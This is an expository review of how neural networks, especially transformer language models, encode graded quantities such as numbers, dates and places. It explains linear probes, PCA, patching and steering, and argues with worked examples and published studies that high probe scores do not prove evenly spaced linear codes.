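# Linear, compressed and curved encodings of graded quantities in neural networks

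## Activations, directions, probes and steering

A neural network turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer until it produces an output. These lists contain all the information a trained network has about its input. Some of this information is categorical, such as whether a word is French. Much of it is graded or ordered, such as the size of a number, a date, the day of the week, or the count of characters so far in a line. The rule that assigns a list to each value of a graded quantity is the quantity's encoding, or code. It determines how the list for 3 relates to the lists for 4 and 90. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, have commonly assumed the simplest code, in which the lists for successive values are evenly spaced along a straight line.

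### From text to points in a space

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which predict how a text continues, and most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and looks up a vector for each token in a table learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a set of weights converts each position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

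Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that much of the field now uses. A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result, so that the vector at any depth is a running sum:

vector after layer L = starting vector of the token + everything that layers 1 to L have added

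This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the network's vector at one layer and one token position. In most work on graded quantities, that vector is taken from the residual stream. It has a few hundred coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Take the prompt "What is the sum of 37 and 20?" and record the activation at the token 37, at some middle layer. Put 38 in place of 37 and the activation comes out slightly different. Running through all the numbers from 1 to 100 yields a hundred activations. (Some models split numbers into digits. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, worked with such models and took the activation at the last digit.)

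A vector with 4,000 coordinates is also a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, where distance, angle and straightness mean the same as they do on paper. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes an activation as a point that lies more or less far along thousands of directions. A direction is a fixed vector d of length one. The position of an activation h along it is the dot product d·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Directions need not follow the coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions, since there is no reason to expect single coordinates to be especially meaningful.

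### The linear hypothesis and its assumption about degree

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents features, the properties of the input it has learned to distinguish, as directions in activation space. When a feature is present, the activation has a component along its direction, and the whole activation is roughly the sum of many such components. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The earliest use of the term they found was in cognitive science in 1976, for the proposal that people encode numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The hypothesis still has no agreed formulation, and *The Linear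 Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses.

For graded quantities, people usually add an assumption about degree. Write h(x) for the activation that goes with the number x. Then:

h(x) = c + x·v

Here c is a constant vector covering everything about the prompt that does not depend on the number, and v is a fixed vector. The formula implies both that the activations for 1 to 100 lie on a straight line and that they are evenly spaced along it. The step from 3 to 4 is v, and so is the step from 93 to 94. The activation for 40 is exactly halfway between those for 20 and 60. Real activations also vary with the surrounding words, so at best the formula holds on average.

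One source of the assumption is the idea that a feature's strength is the length of its vector. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal posts by the AI company's interpretability team, Chris Olah gave two conditions for a representation to be linear in the mathematical sense. Two features present together are represented by the sum of their vectors, and a more intense feature is represented by the same vector scaled up. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applies the second condition to ordered properties such as size and sentiment. On this account, moving along a property's direction changes the property continuously and predictably, though the effect may saturate beyond some point.

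But a feature's intensity is different from a quantity's value. A text can be more or less angry, and more anger is more of the same feature, whereas 80 is not a stronger case of 40. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) draws this distinction for directions that carry a coordinate, such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling the activation along such a direction gives a different cosine, or a number too large to be a cosine, rather than a stronger version of the same one. So one can accept the linear hypothesis and reject the formula. For example, a network might give each of the hundred numbers its own direction, active only for that number. Every feature would then be a direction, but the numbers would not be arranged along a line.

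It is still reasonable to expect something like the formula, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream's coordinates, and if x lies along one direction, a single weighted sum recovers it. This argument is not conclusive, since the MLP then applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sums and can therefore also use codes that are curved or unevenly spaced.

### Tools that observe

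The most common instrument is the linear probe. It is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, plus a constant, which a researcher fits to predict a label:

predicted x = w·h + b

To fit a linear probe, the researcher collects activations for many prompts whose numbers are known, chooses the weights w and constant b that minimize the squared error, and tests the result on prompts held back from the fitting. The test is essential because, with 4,000 coordinates and only a hundred activations, some set of weights will nearly always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Penalizing large weights reduces this problem. It also matters whether the held-back prompts contain new numbers or only new wording around the old ones.

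The usual score is R², the share of the label's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the labels from their mean)

A probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts the mean. The score depends on the range of the labels as much as on how the network encodes them. Suppose a probe typically misses by 5, so that its mean squared error is 25. On the numbers 1 to 100, which have a variance of about 833, its R² is 1 − 25/833, or 0.97, even though it cannot reliably tell 37 from 40. On the numbers 1 to 10, which have a variance of 8.25, the same error would give an R² of about −2.

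The wording around a number also affects the activation, so researchers often average over many contexts. The centroid for 37 is the mean activation over many inputs that contain 37 in the relevant place. A plot of a hundred centroids is much clearer than a plot of thousands of single activations, but it hides how far the single activations scatter.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way of looking at such a set of points. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Unlike a probe, it does not use the labels. If the centroids for 1 to 100 lie on a straight line, the first component accounts for all of the variance among them, even if they are unevenly spaced. To judge the spacing, one has to plot position along the component against x. If the centroids lie at equal intervals around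 a circle, the first two components each account for half of the variance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, that much of the information a researcher wants may not lie where the variance is greatest. The circle of weekdays that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* appears in the second and third components of the activations they isolated.

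A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without being told what to look for. It is a second, smaller network, trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of vectors while using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ z₁·f₁ + z₂·f₂ + z₃·f₃ + …, with nearly all the coefficients z equal to zero

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients. Each dictionary vector f, together with its coefficient, is a sparse feature. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has coordinates, because researchers suspect that networks represent more features than the activation space has dimensions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used the method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Applied to the numbers 1 to 100, the method could return one feature whose coefficient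 grows with the number, or a dozen features, each active over a short stretch such as 30 to 40. Both dictionaries would be lists of directions, but only the first would resemble the formula.

All of these methods are observational. They show that an activation contains information about the number, but Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses that information. An activation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

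### Tools that intervene

To find out what the network uses, one has to change an activation and see how the output changes. Patching replaces all or part of an activation with one recorded from another input. For example, one can run the model on "What is the sum of 64 and 20?" and store the activation at 64, then ask for the sum of 37 and 20 and replace the activation at 37 with the stored one at the same layer. If the answer changes from 57 to 84, the patched activation carried the information about the first number that the later layers needed. Zhu and colleagues found a similar effect with larger numbers. After they patched in the digits of 9999, a model that had added 5678 and 1234 gave the sum of 9999 and 1234 instead.

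Patching a whole activation requires no assumption about the shape of the encoding, because the network itself produced the replacement. For the same reason, it reveals nothing about that shape. A researcher can make the test more specific by swapping only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction, but the test then depends on that direction being the right one and on one direction being enough.

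Linear steering goes further and constructs an activation that no input supplied:

new h = old h + α·d

The number α sets how far the activation moves along the direction d. If the formula h(x) = c + x·v is correct, adding 10·v anywhere in the range produces the activation for a number 10 higher, so 37 becomes 47 and 80 becomes 90. Researchers commonly take d from the difference between two centroids, or from the weights of a probe, scaled to length one.

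A probe's weights may point well away from the line on which the numbers lie, because they are chosen for prediction, which includes cancelling whatever else varies along with the number. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost at right angles, unless both have lengths close to one. Barez and colleagues count successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but steering may alter several features at once and work through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use.

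### Other shapes for the same hundred numbers

A transformer can encode a quantity along a curve, or along a straight line with uneven spacing. On a compressed line, the values lie along one direction, but the steps between them shrink as the values grow. For example, if h(x) = c + log(x)·v, the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. A saturating line approaches a limit, so that 90 and 100 nearly coincide while 1 and 10 remain well apart. A circular code places the values around a closed loop with the last next to the first, which would suit weekdays or the final digit of a number. A helical code combines one straight component with one or more circles, so that a number's position reflects both its size and, say, its final digit. The activations may also follow an open curve that bends through several dimensions. The curve or surface that activations trace as a quantity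 varies is called its feature manifold.

Tools that assume a straight, evenly spaced line run on any set of activations, even when the true code is compressed or curved. Many results depend on these tools. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) remarked in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* that causal analysis of networks typically intervenes only on linear representations. Barez and colleagues describe newer methods that steer along curves, but the straight-line tools remain standard. A linear probe fitted to points on a helix still returns weights and an R². Subtracting one centroid from another always gives a vector, which can then be added at any other point. On the logarithmic line above, the vector that leads from 1 to 2 also leads from 50 to 100.

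## What "linear" can mean, and what a linear probe shows

A researcher who calls a quantity's code linear may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse because all of them hold for the ideal line h(x) = c + x·v:

- Linear readability: some weights w and constant b give w·h(x) + b ≈ x for every value x in the range.
- Even spacing: equal steps in the quantity are equal steps along one line.
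- Uniform steering: adding α·v to the activation makes the model behave as if the quantity were α higher, whatever it was before.

Readability depends on what an outside observer can extract from the activations, spacing is a property of the activations themselves, and steering depends on what later layers do with them. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes readability from steering for one graded quantity, a robot's progress through its task. The paper counts progress as decodable if a linear map recovers it with low error, and as steerable only if changing its value makes the model respond as it would to inputs from the stage of the task that the new value represents.

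Lee and colleagues trace a similar division to Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch, who in 2024 separated a measurement version of the linear hypothesis from an intervention version and unified the two using a suitable inner product. Their theory covers a model's last layer and concepts that come in opposed pairs, such as male and female. It is of little use for graded quantities, because two points always lie on a line, and studying curvature or spacing requires at least three.

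Chris Olah's note for Anthropic gives two conditions for linearity, addition and scaling, and even a circle of weekdays can meet both. Olah considered also requiring that a linear function can nearly recover a feature's intensity, but left the matter open.

Even spacing nearly guarantees the other two. Adding α·v to the activation for x then gives the activation for x + α, and the later layers will respond to the new value unless they take the quantity from somewhere else. A probe can also read x, provided that other features do not interfere too much. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* estimates how many dimensions this requires. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of m feature vectors, of which at most k are active at once. A nonlinear method can recover every feature from about k·log(m/k) dimensions, whereas linear recovery needs a number that grows nearly as k². So a linear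 probe can fail to read a quantity even when it is encoded along a straight line. Researchers usually want to infer a line from a successful probe, which is a much weaker inference.

### Codes that a probe reads perfectly

Suppose a network gives each number two coordinates, h(x) = (x, x²). A probe with weights (1, 0) returns x exactly, so its R² is 1. The points lie on a parabola, so the step between consecutive numbers varies. It is (1, 7) from 3 to 4 and (1, 187) from 93 to 94. Adding the smaller step to the activation for 93 gives (94, 8656). The probe then returns 94, but a later layer that recovers x from the square root of the second coordinate gets about 93.04. A linear probe can therefore read x exactly even though the points are unevenly spaced and adding a fixed vector doesn't change that layer's value of x by a fixed amount. A researcher who used the probe to check the intervention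 would wrongly conclude that it had worked for that layer.

A linear probe also succeeds on the code that gives each number from 1 to 100 its own direction, although this code does not represent order. Each number has one coordinate, equal to 1 for that number and 0 for the others, so a probe with weights 1, 2, 3, …, 100 recovers every number exactly. But all hundred points are equally far from one another, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 93.

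Both examples follow from the form of the probe. It can exactly recover any function of x that is a weighted sum of the code's coordinates plus a constant, and no other function. From the parabola, it can recover x, x² and 3x² − 2x. Three or more values cannot be evenly spaced in both x and x², so being able to read a quantity with a linear probe does not imply that the code spaces its values evenly.

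Each extra coordinate that is not already a weighted sum of the others lets a linear probe read more functions. Once there are at least as many dimensions as distinct values, a probe can generally fit any labels, because n values give only n equations for at least n weights. Putting the same numbers in new sentences does not help much, because it adds scatter but no new values. Cacioli (2026) ran into this problem in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, with 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and a model with 4,096 dimensions. The probe's R² was 1.0 at every layer, so it could not be used to choose a layer. To check the probe's direction, Cacioli required a correlation above 0.80 between the first principal component of the centroids and the logarithm of the number.

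Collecting many more values than dimensions removes the guarantee of a perfect fit, but a linear probe can still fit an untrained network well. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of numbers between −1 and 1 through 256 random cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers with an R² close to 1. This works because weighted sums of enough random nonlinear functions can closely approximate almost any smooth function of the input. The untrained network mapped the square region of possible inputs to a saddle-shaped surface. Training the network to report the two numbers, with a penalty on large weights, turned the surface into a flat plane, but the probe scored equally well on both surfaces.

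### Three scores worked by hand

High dimension is not the only way to get a high score. Place values evenly around a half circle, with the lowest at angle 0 and the highest at angle π, so that h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ). The second coordinate rises and falls symmetrically about the middle, so it is uncorrelated with θ and the best probe gives it no weight. With one useful coordinate left, R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances. The variance of θ is π²/12, the variance of cos θ is 1/2, and their covariance is −2/π:

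R² = (2/π)² / (π²/12 × 1/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.9855

That is almost exactly the 0.985 that *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports for a character count that does not lie along a single line. On a scale from 0 to 100, the half-circle probe's typical error is only 3.5, but the errors are systematic. The probe outputs 9.5 for 0 and 90.5 for 100, and its output rises by only half a unit as the true value goes from 0 to 5. Near the middle, its output changes about 27% more than the true value does.

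Now take a purely logarithmic code, with one coordinate equal to log x, and values spread uniformly over (0, N]. Changing N only adds a constant to the logarithms, so the score does not depend on it. Writing u = x/N, the variance of u is 1/12, the variance of log u is 1, and their covariance is 1/4:

R² = (1/4)² / (1/12 × 1) = 0.75

The probe scores 0.75 even though the code contains the number exactly. The code also keeps all the values in order, so it would support any comparison of which number is larger. The score falls short of 1 only because the probe's target is x instead of log x.

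Apply the same code to the years 1900 to 2000. Over a narrow range, 1 − R² is approximately a²/15, where a is half the width of the range divided by its midpoint. Here a is 50/1950, which gives an R² of about 0.99996. The step from 1900 to 1901 is still some 5% longer than the step from 1999 to 2000, but a probe that ignores the difference typically misses by only ten weeks. No realistic amount of noise would leave the two codes distinguishable by their scores. What matters is the ratio of the highest value to the lowest:

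| Values, spread uniformly | Highest ÷ lowest | R² of a logarithmic code read as linear |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2000 | 1.05 | 0.99996 |
| 50 to 100 | 2 | 0.992 |
| 10 to 100 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 1 to 100 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.77 |

### The argument from a good probe to a linear code

Written out in full, the usual inference is:

1. A linear probe predicts the quantity with a high R².
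2. So some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates nearly equals the quantity, for every value.
3. So the activations lie along one line, evenly spaced.
4. So adding a fixed vector along that line changes the quantity by a fixed amount.

A probe can have a high R² without its output being close to the true quantity at every value, because R² averages the error over all values. The probe on the half circle scores 0.9855 but barely distinguishes the lowest values from one another. Inferring near-equality at every value from a high R² also assumes that the weights would work for values outside the fit, and this assumption fails if the probe has simply solved one equation per value.

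Even if the near-equality holds, the activations need not form an evenly spaced line. The equation w·h(x) + b = x fixes each activation's position along w but does not constrain its position in the directions at right angles to w. The parabola satisfies the equation exactly, and so does the code with a separate coordinate for every number. This is the main gap in the argument, and better data or a better score cannot close it, because the probe discards the part of the activation that contains the missing information.

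Even if a quantity is encoded along a straight line, pushing activations along that line changes the output only if later layers use it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) identifies the assumption that a direction good for reading a quantity is also good for changing it, and reports cases in which pushing along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength tried.

People often steer a model by adding a probe's weights directly to the activation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* objects that weights and displacements are different kinds of object. If a coordinate is recorded in units a tenth the size, every displacement along it becomes ten times larger, while the probe's weight on it must become ten times smaller to give the same output. The weights can therefore match a displacement in one set of units but not in another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*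 (2026) gives the standard conversion, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. The result is the direction in which activations move on average as the probe's output rises.

On a curve, though, an average direction may not be the right direction at any point. For the half circle, the conversion gives the diameter that joins the lowest value to the highest. Moving an activation from the lowest value halfway along that diameter puts it at the centre of the circle, where the probe reads 50 even though the activation is equally far from every value in the code.

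### Why readability still matters

A successful linear probe is still informative, because the next layer also starts from weighted sums and so can, in principle, extract whatever the probe extracts. Nelson Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that a neuron in that layer can select a linearly represented feature and respond to it in a single step, which a nonlinear representation would not allow. By contrast, an elaborate enough decoder could extract quantities that the network itself would need several more layers to compute. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) goes further and attributes the success of linear readouts to architectural constraints.

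The defence is sound but limited, and it applies to curved codes too. A later layer that reads only the first coordinate of the parabola gets evenly spaced values of x, and adding (1, 0) raises its reading by exactly one from any starting point. So whether a code can be steered uniformly depends on which of its coordinates the later layers use, as well as on its shape. The defence shows that the quantity is available to later layers, but not that any neuron has the probe's weights. It is weakest where the probe had thousands of weights and only 26 values to fit, since training gives a network no particular reason to arrive at the same solution.

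### Checks that tell the codes apart

The simplest check is to widen the range, especially to include small values, since a thousand values between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 would not distinguish a linear code from a logarithmic one. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, suggest that narrow ranges may explain some reports of linear number codes. Cacioli similarly reconciles conflicting studies by proposing that the geometry is logarithmic overall but smooth enough for linear probes to succeed. The calculations above limit how much this can explain. If the code were a single logarithmic coordinate, a linear probe over uniform values from 1 to 1,000 could not score above 0.77, so a probe that scores 0.95 there must be using something else in the activation.

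Testing a probe on values held out of its training data, rather than just on new sentences, reveals whether it has memorised the labels. In the code with one coordinate per number, fitting the probe does not set a sensible weight for a number it never saw. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, had to hold out values because they probed the table of token vectors, which contains only one vector for each number from 0 to 999. They divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested on each group in turn. They also confirmed that their probes scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled ones.

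But the half circle passes easily if the held-out values lie among the fitted ones. It fails when the researcher holds out one end of the range. A probe fitted to the half-circle values from 0 to 50 has an R² of 0.999 on them. On the remaining values, its reading climbs from 49 at 50 to 59 at 75, then falls back to 49 at 100. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar failure in a real model. It trained probes for different values of the mean of a normal distribution, from 300 to 700. Each probe worked only near its own value, and performance decayed with distance along the curve.

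Fitting probes for several functions of x is also informative. A probe for log x would score 1 on the logarithmic code, where a probe for x scores 0.75, and some studies, such as *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), fit the logarithm from the start. Kadlčík and colleagues compared linear, logarithmic, sinusoidal and binary probes, and the sinusoidal one recovered the most held-out numbers. The comparison somewhat favored the sinusoidal probe, which chose among a thousand candidates after a learned projection to 100 dimensions, while the linear probe's output had to round to the correct integer. On the numbers 0 to 999, a linear probe with an R² of 0.99996 would still be off by nearly 2 on average and would get most of them wrong. Comparing targets also cannot rule out the parabola, which gives a perfect score for both x and x².

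Distances between centroids do rule it out, because they depend on the whole activation and not only on the part that a probe selects. They test separately whether the code is straight and whether its steps are equal. If the code is straight, the distance from the first value to the last equals the sum of the steps between. On a half circle with equal steps, it is only 2/π of that sum, about 64%. On a logarithmic line, the distances add up correctly but the steps shrink. Cacioli measured the distances between all 325 pairs of the 26 centroids and compared them with differences in x, in log x and in a power of x. The linear version was never the best fit. AlQuabeh and colleagues found that the choice of projection also matters. PCA, which does not use the labels, showed compressed spacing. A projection fitted to the numbers did not show it consistently, since such a fit favours directions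 that make the spacing look even.

One can also reverse the prediction and measure how much of the activation's variance a linear function of the quantity explains. For the half circle, this reverse R² is 0.83, compared with a forward R² of 0.9855. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for the one trained with a penalty. They then tested DINOv3, an image model, on cartoon scenes with twelve known position coordinates, and found a forward R² of 0.88 and a reverse R² of 0.18. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because an image model also represents colours, shapes and much else. The variance explained was about a third of the most that any linear code for twelve coordinates could have explained. However, a faithful curved code and a small straight one among other features can have the same low reverse R², so the score alone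 does not show which the model uses.

The most familiar check is to train a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a large gap between their scores as a sign of a nonlinear code. The gap is sometimes clear. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), linear probes were poor at recovering a model's answers to three-digit sums, while other probes were accurate. But flexible probes are also better at memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the arbitrary labels. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slight advantage on the real task could easily have come from its greater capacity.

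The absence of a gap is equally hard to interpret. On the parabola both probes are perfect, and on the half circle a nonlinear probe can gain at most 0.0145. *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation* (Lutterbach and Hoy, 2026) corrected linear probes of galaxy images for curvature and gained between 0.006 and 0.010 in R² within local neighbourhoods. Noise can hide even gains this small. In simulations for *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), with two groups of points on a sphere and noise in every direction, nonlinear probes and a method given the true sphere both recovered almost none of what the linear probe had lost to curvature.

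## The evidence for one direction per quantity

Some of the best evidence that models encode quantities along straight lines comes from studies with far more examples than an activation has coordinates, so their probes could not fit the values exactly just by having a coefficient for each one. Other studies shift activations along a fitted direction and check whether the model's answers change accordingly. Together, these studies cover dates, places, populations and the numbers in sums.

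### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, artworks and news stories through Llama-2, a family of open language models from Meta. They took the activation at the last token of each name and fitted ridge probes, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights. These are the scores for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, on names held back from the fitting:

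| Names | Quantity | Count | Linear probe R² | MLP probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Latitude and longitude | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | Latitude and longitude | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
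| News headlines | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The MLP probes improved on the linear probes by at most 0.015. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable", but only linear decodability follows from it.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the main objection, that a probe could score well even if the model had one direction per country and no map, as it can when each number has its own direction. To test this, they held out whole countries or centuries. For each held-out name, they measured how often another name's prediction landed closer to its true place or date than its own prediction did. An error of 0.5 is chance. For historical figures the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119, but for places worldwide it rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put unseen countries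 in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. They inferred that the probes were memorising the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones.

That conversion includes the spacing between values. When they fitted probes to a few principal components and then added more, rank correlation with the true values rose much faster than R². The probes could therefore recover the order with few weights but needed many more to recover the values themselves. They conjectured that the underlying code was a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place or date represented as a weighted sum of the nearest points.

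Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran two of these analyses to see how much of the score came from sorting names into the right country or century. Some 99.6% of the variance in year of death lies between centuries, so R² barely registers order within one. There, predictions from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true years. That looks like a model that stores centuries instead of years, but a noisy straight line would look the same. Suppose the activation holds the true value plus random error of the same size everywhere. If w is the share of variance within groups, the expected correlation within them is:

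r = √( w / (w + (1 − R²)/R²) )

With w at 0.004 and the probe's R² at 0.78, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.12 within a century. The probe's median error was 95 years, so it could hardly have ordered people within a century. For places, the formula predicts correlations within countries of 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude, but Barenholtz found 0.35 and 0.23. The dates are therefore compatible with a line, while the places seem to cluster by country more than they would on a noisy map.

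Barenholtz mainly examines where the information comes from. Averaged word vectors from a fixed table, with no network to process the name, gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. This weakens the claim that the model builds a timeline, but it doesn't settle the shape of the code, since word vectors could lie along a line or a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that vectors built on word co-occurrence trace curves whose coordinates are waves, and derives how well a linear probe can decode coordinates from such vectors.

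In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method that fits no weights. They subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones and used the result as a time axis, which put US presidential speeches in fairly accurate chronological order. This method leaves little room for memorisation, but they chose measures that emphasise relative order, so any code that consistently increases along the axis would score well.

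### Pushing along a direction

Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a small intervention. They fixed the output of one neuron, which correlated with release dates at 0.77, and this changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested such effects systematically. For each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, they recorded the model's activation and answer for 1,000 well-known people or places. They then used partial least squares, a relative of PCA for finding directions that vary with a label. With seven components, they could predict the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2's answers for birth year with an R² of 0.91. Across models and properties, two to six dimensions carried 95% of the readable information, which is more than one dimension but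 very few for a space of 5,120.

Heinzerling and Inui called a representation monotonic if the activations lie along one direction in the same order as the values. To test this, they added multiples of a single component to the activations and correlated the size of the addition with the rank of the answer. The average correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.65 for population. The correlation for elevation was high even though the probes predicted it poorly, with an R² of 0.43.

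The rank correlation can be high even when equal steps in the activation change the answer very unevenly. The model correctly gave the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As Heinzerling and Inui pushed the activation forward in ten equal steps along the first component, the answer stayed at 1902 for two steps, rose to 1929 and then 1932, and settled at 1941. In the other direction it went through 1887, 1882, 1883, 1619, 1888 and 1815. The rank correlation for the whole series was 0.91. For the population of Zittau, a German town, one step up changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and later steps raised it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Ten steps down lowered it only to 12,000. These changes are uneven even on a logarithmic scale. Heinzerling and Inui concluded that the activation space was apparently monotonic in this direction but "not linear". They suspected that familiar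 figures, such as the populations of China and the world, were drawing the answers towards them.

The directions also affected properties other than their own. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the model's answers about year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this effect is reasonable, since people born later usually die later, but Heinzerling and Inui suggested that models may also have a general small-to-large direction that several properties share.

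*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to comparisons such as whether one footballer was born before another. Moving the second person's activation along the first component changed the answer more often than moving it along a random direction, at least in the first half of the layers. For latitude, the advantage was small. The score counted every changed answer, whichever way it changed, so the test is weaker than Heinzerling and Inui's and could not have detected uneven spacing.

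A more demanding test is to aim for a particular value. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) did this for verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". They extracted vectors from contexts that used 22 such verbs and fitted a direction that predicted each verb's bias on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they moved each vector just far enough for its predicted bias to reach a chosen target, and added the result to the model's activation in a new sentence. Changing each bias b to 1 − b reversed the relation between a verb's bias and the model's preference in the new sentence. Setting all the biases to the same extreme removed the differences between verbs. This is good evidence that the model uses distance along the direction as well as order, at least roughly. It doesn't show that equal steps have equal effects, because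 they tested only whether the lines fitted to the relation between bias and preference sloped up, sloped down or were flat.

### Sums with numbers of two to ten digits

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* states the linear claim most directly for numbers. Zhu, Dai and Sui wrote 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits, with both numbers in a problem the same length. They ran these through two sizes of LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B and fitted ridge probes at every layer. The probes predicted each input from the activations at its last digit, and the model's answer from those at the last token of the prompt. Correlation and R² were high at every layer, including the first. Two-layer MLP probes with 256 hidden units had no clear advantage.

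The probes predicted log₂(x) because the numbers covered too wide a range for a stable fit to x itself. On an evenly spaced line from 10 to 10 billion, every number below ten million would sit in the first thousandth of the length. "Linearly" in the title therefore refers to a linear readout of log-magnitude.

A probe could also get a high R² from a number's length alone. The nine lengths are equally common, so the variance between lengths, in units of log₁₀, is 80/12, or 6.67. Uniform sampling within a length adds only 0.065. A predictor given only the number of digits would therefore score 6.67/6.73, or 0.99. The first-layer probes seem to have done little more than this, since their predictions for numbers of the same length fell into flat bands. By layer 10 of the smaller LLaMA-2, the predictions were close to the true values. Zhu and colleagues also ran a control in which the probe had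 to predict a random number of the same length as the real one. It did consistently worse, so the activations contain information beyond length.

At every layer, fewer than half of the straight-line probe's predictions fell within 1% of the true number. This is a strict test over such a wide range. If the errors were normally distributed, getting half the predictions that close would require an R² above 0.99999, so a fairly accurate logarithmic code could easily fail. But a model can't add 5,678 and 1,234 using estimates that are off by 50 or more, so it must get the exact digits some other way. Kadlčík and colleagues recovered exact integers from token vectors with wave-shaped probes, and *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports over 80% accuracy for such probes in nearly all its tests across the layers of six models. The imprecision may therefore come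 from the straight-line probe rather than the model.

Patching single digits supports the same conclusion. When Mistral-7B adds 5678 and 1234, a probe at the 6 can read the value of the digits so far, 56. Zhu and colleagues replaced the activation there with the one from the same position in 9999, where the digits so far make 99. If later layers used this running value, the model should have added 9978 to 1234. It answered 7212, the sum of 5978 and 1234, so the patch had only changed the 6 to a 9. The addition evidently did not depend on the running value that the probe could read at that position.

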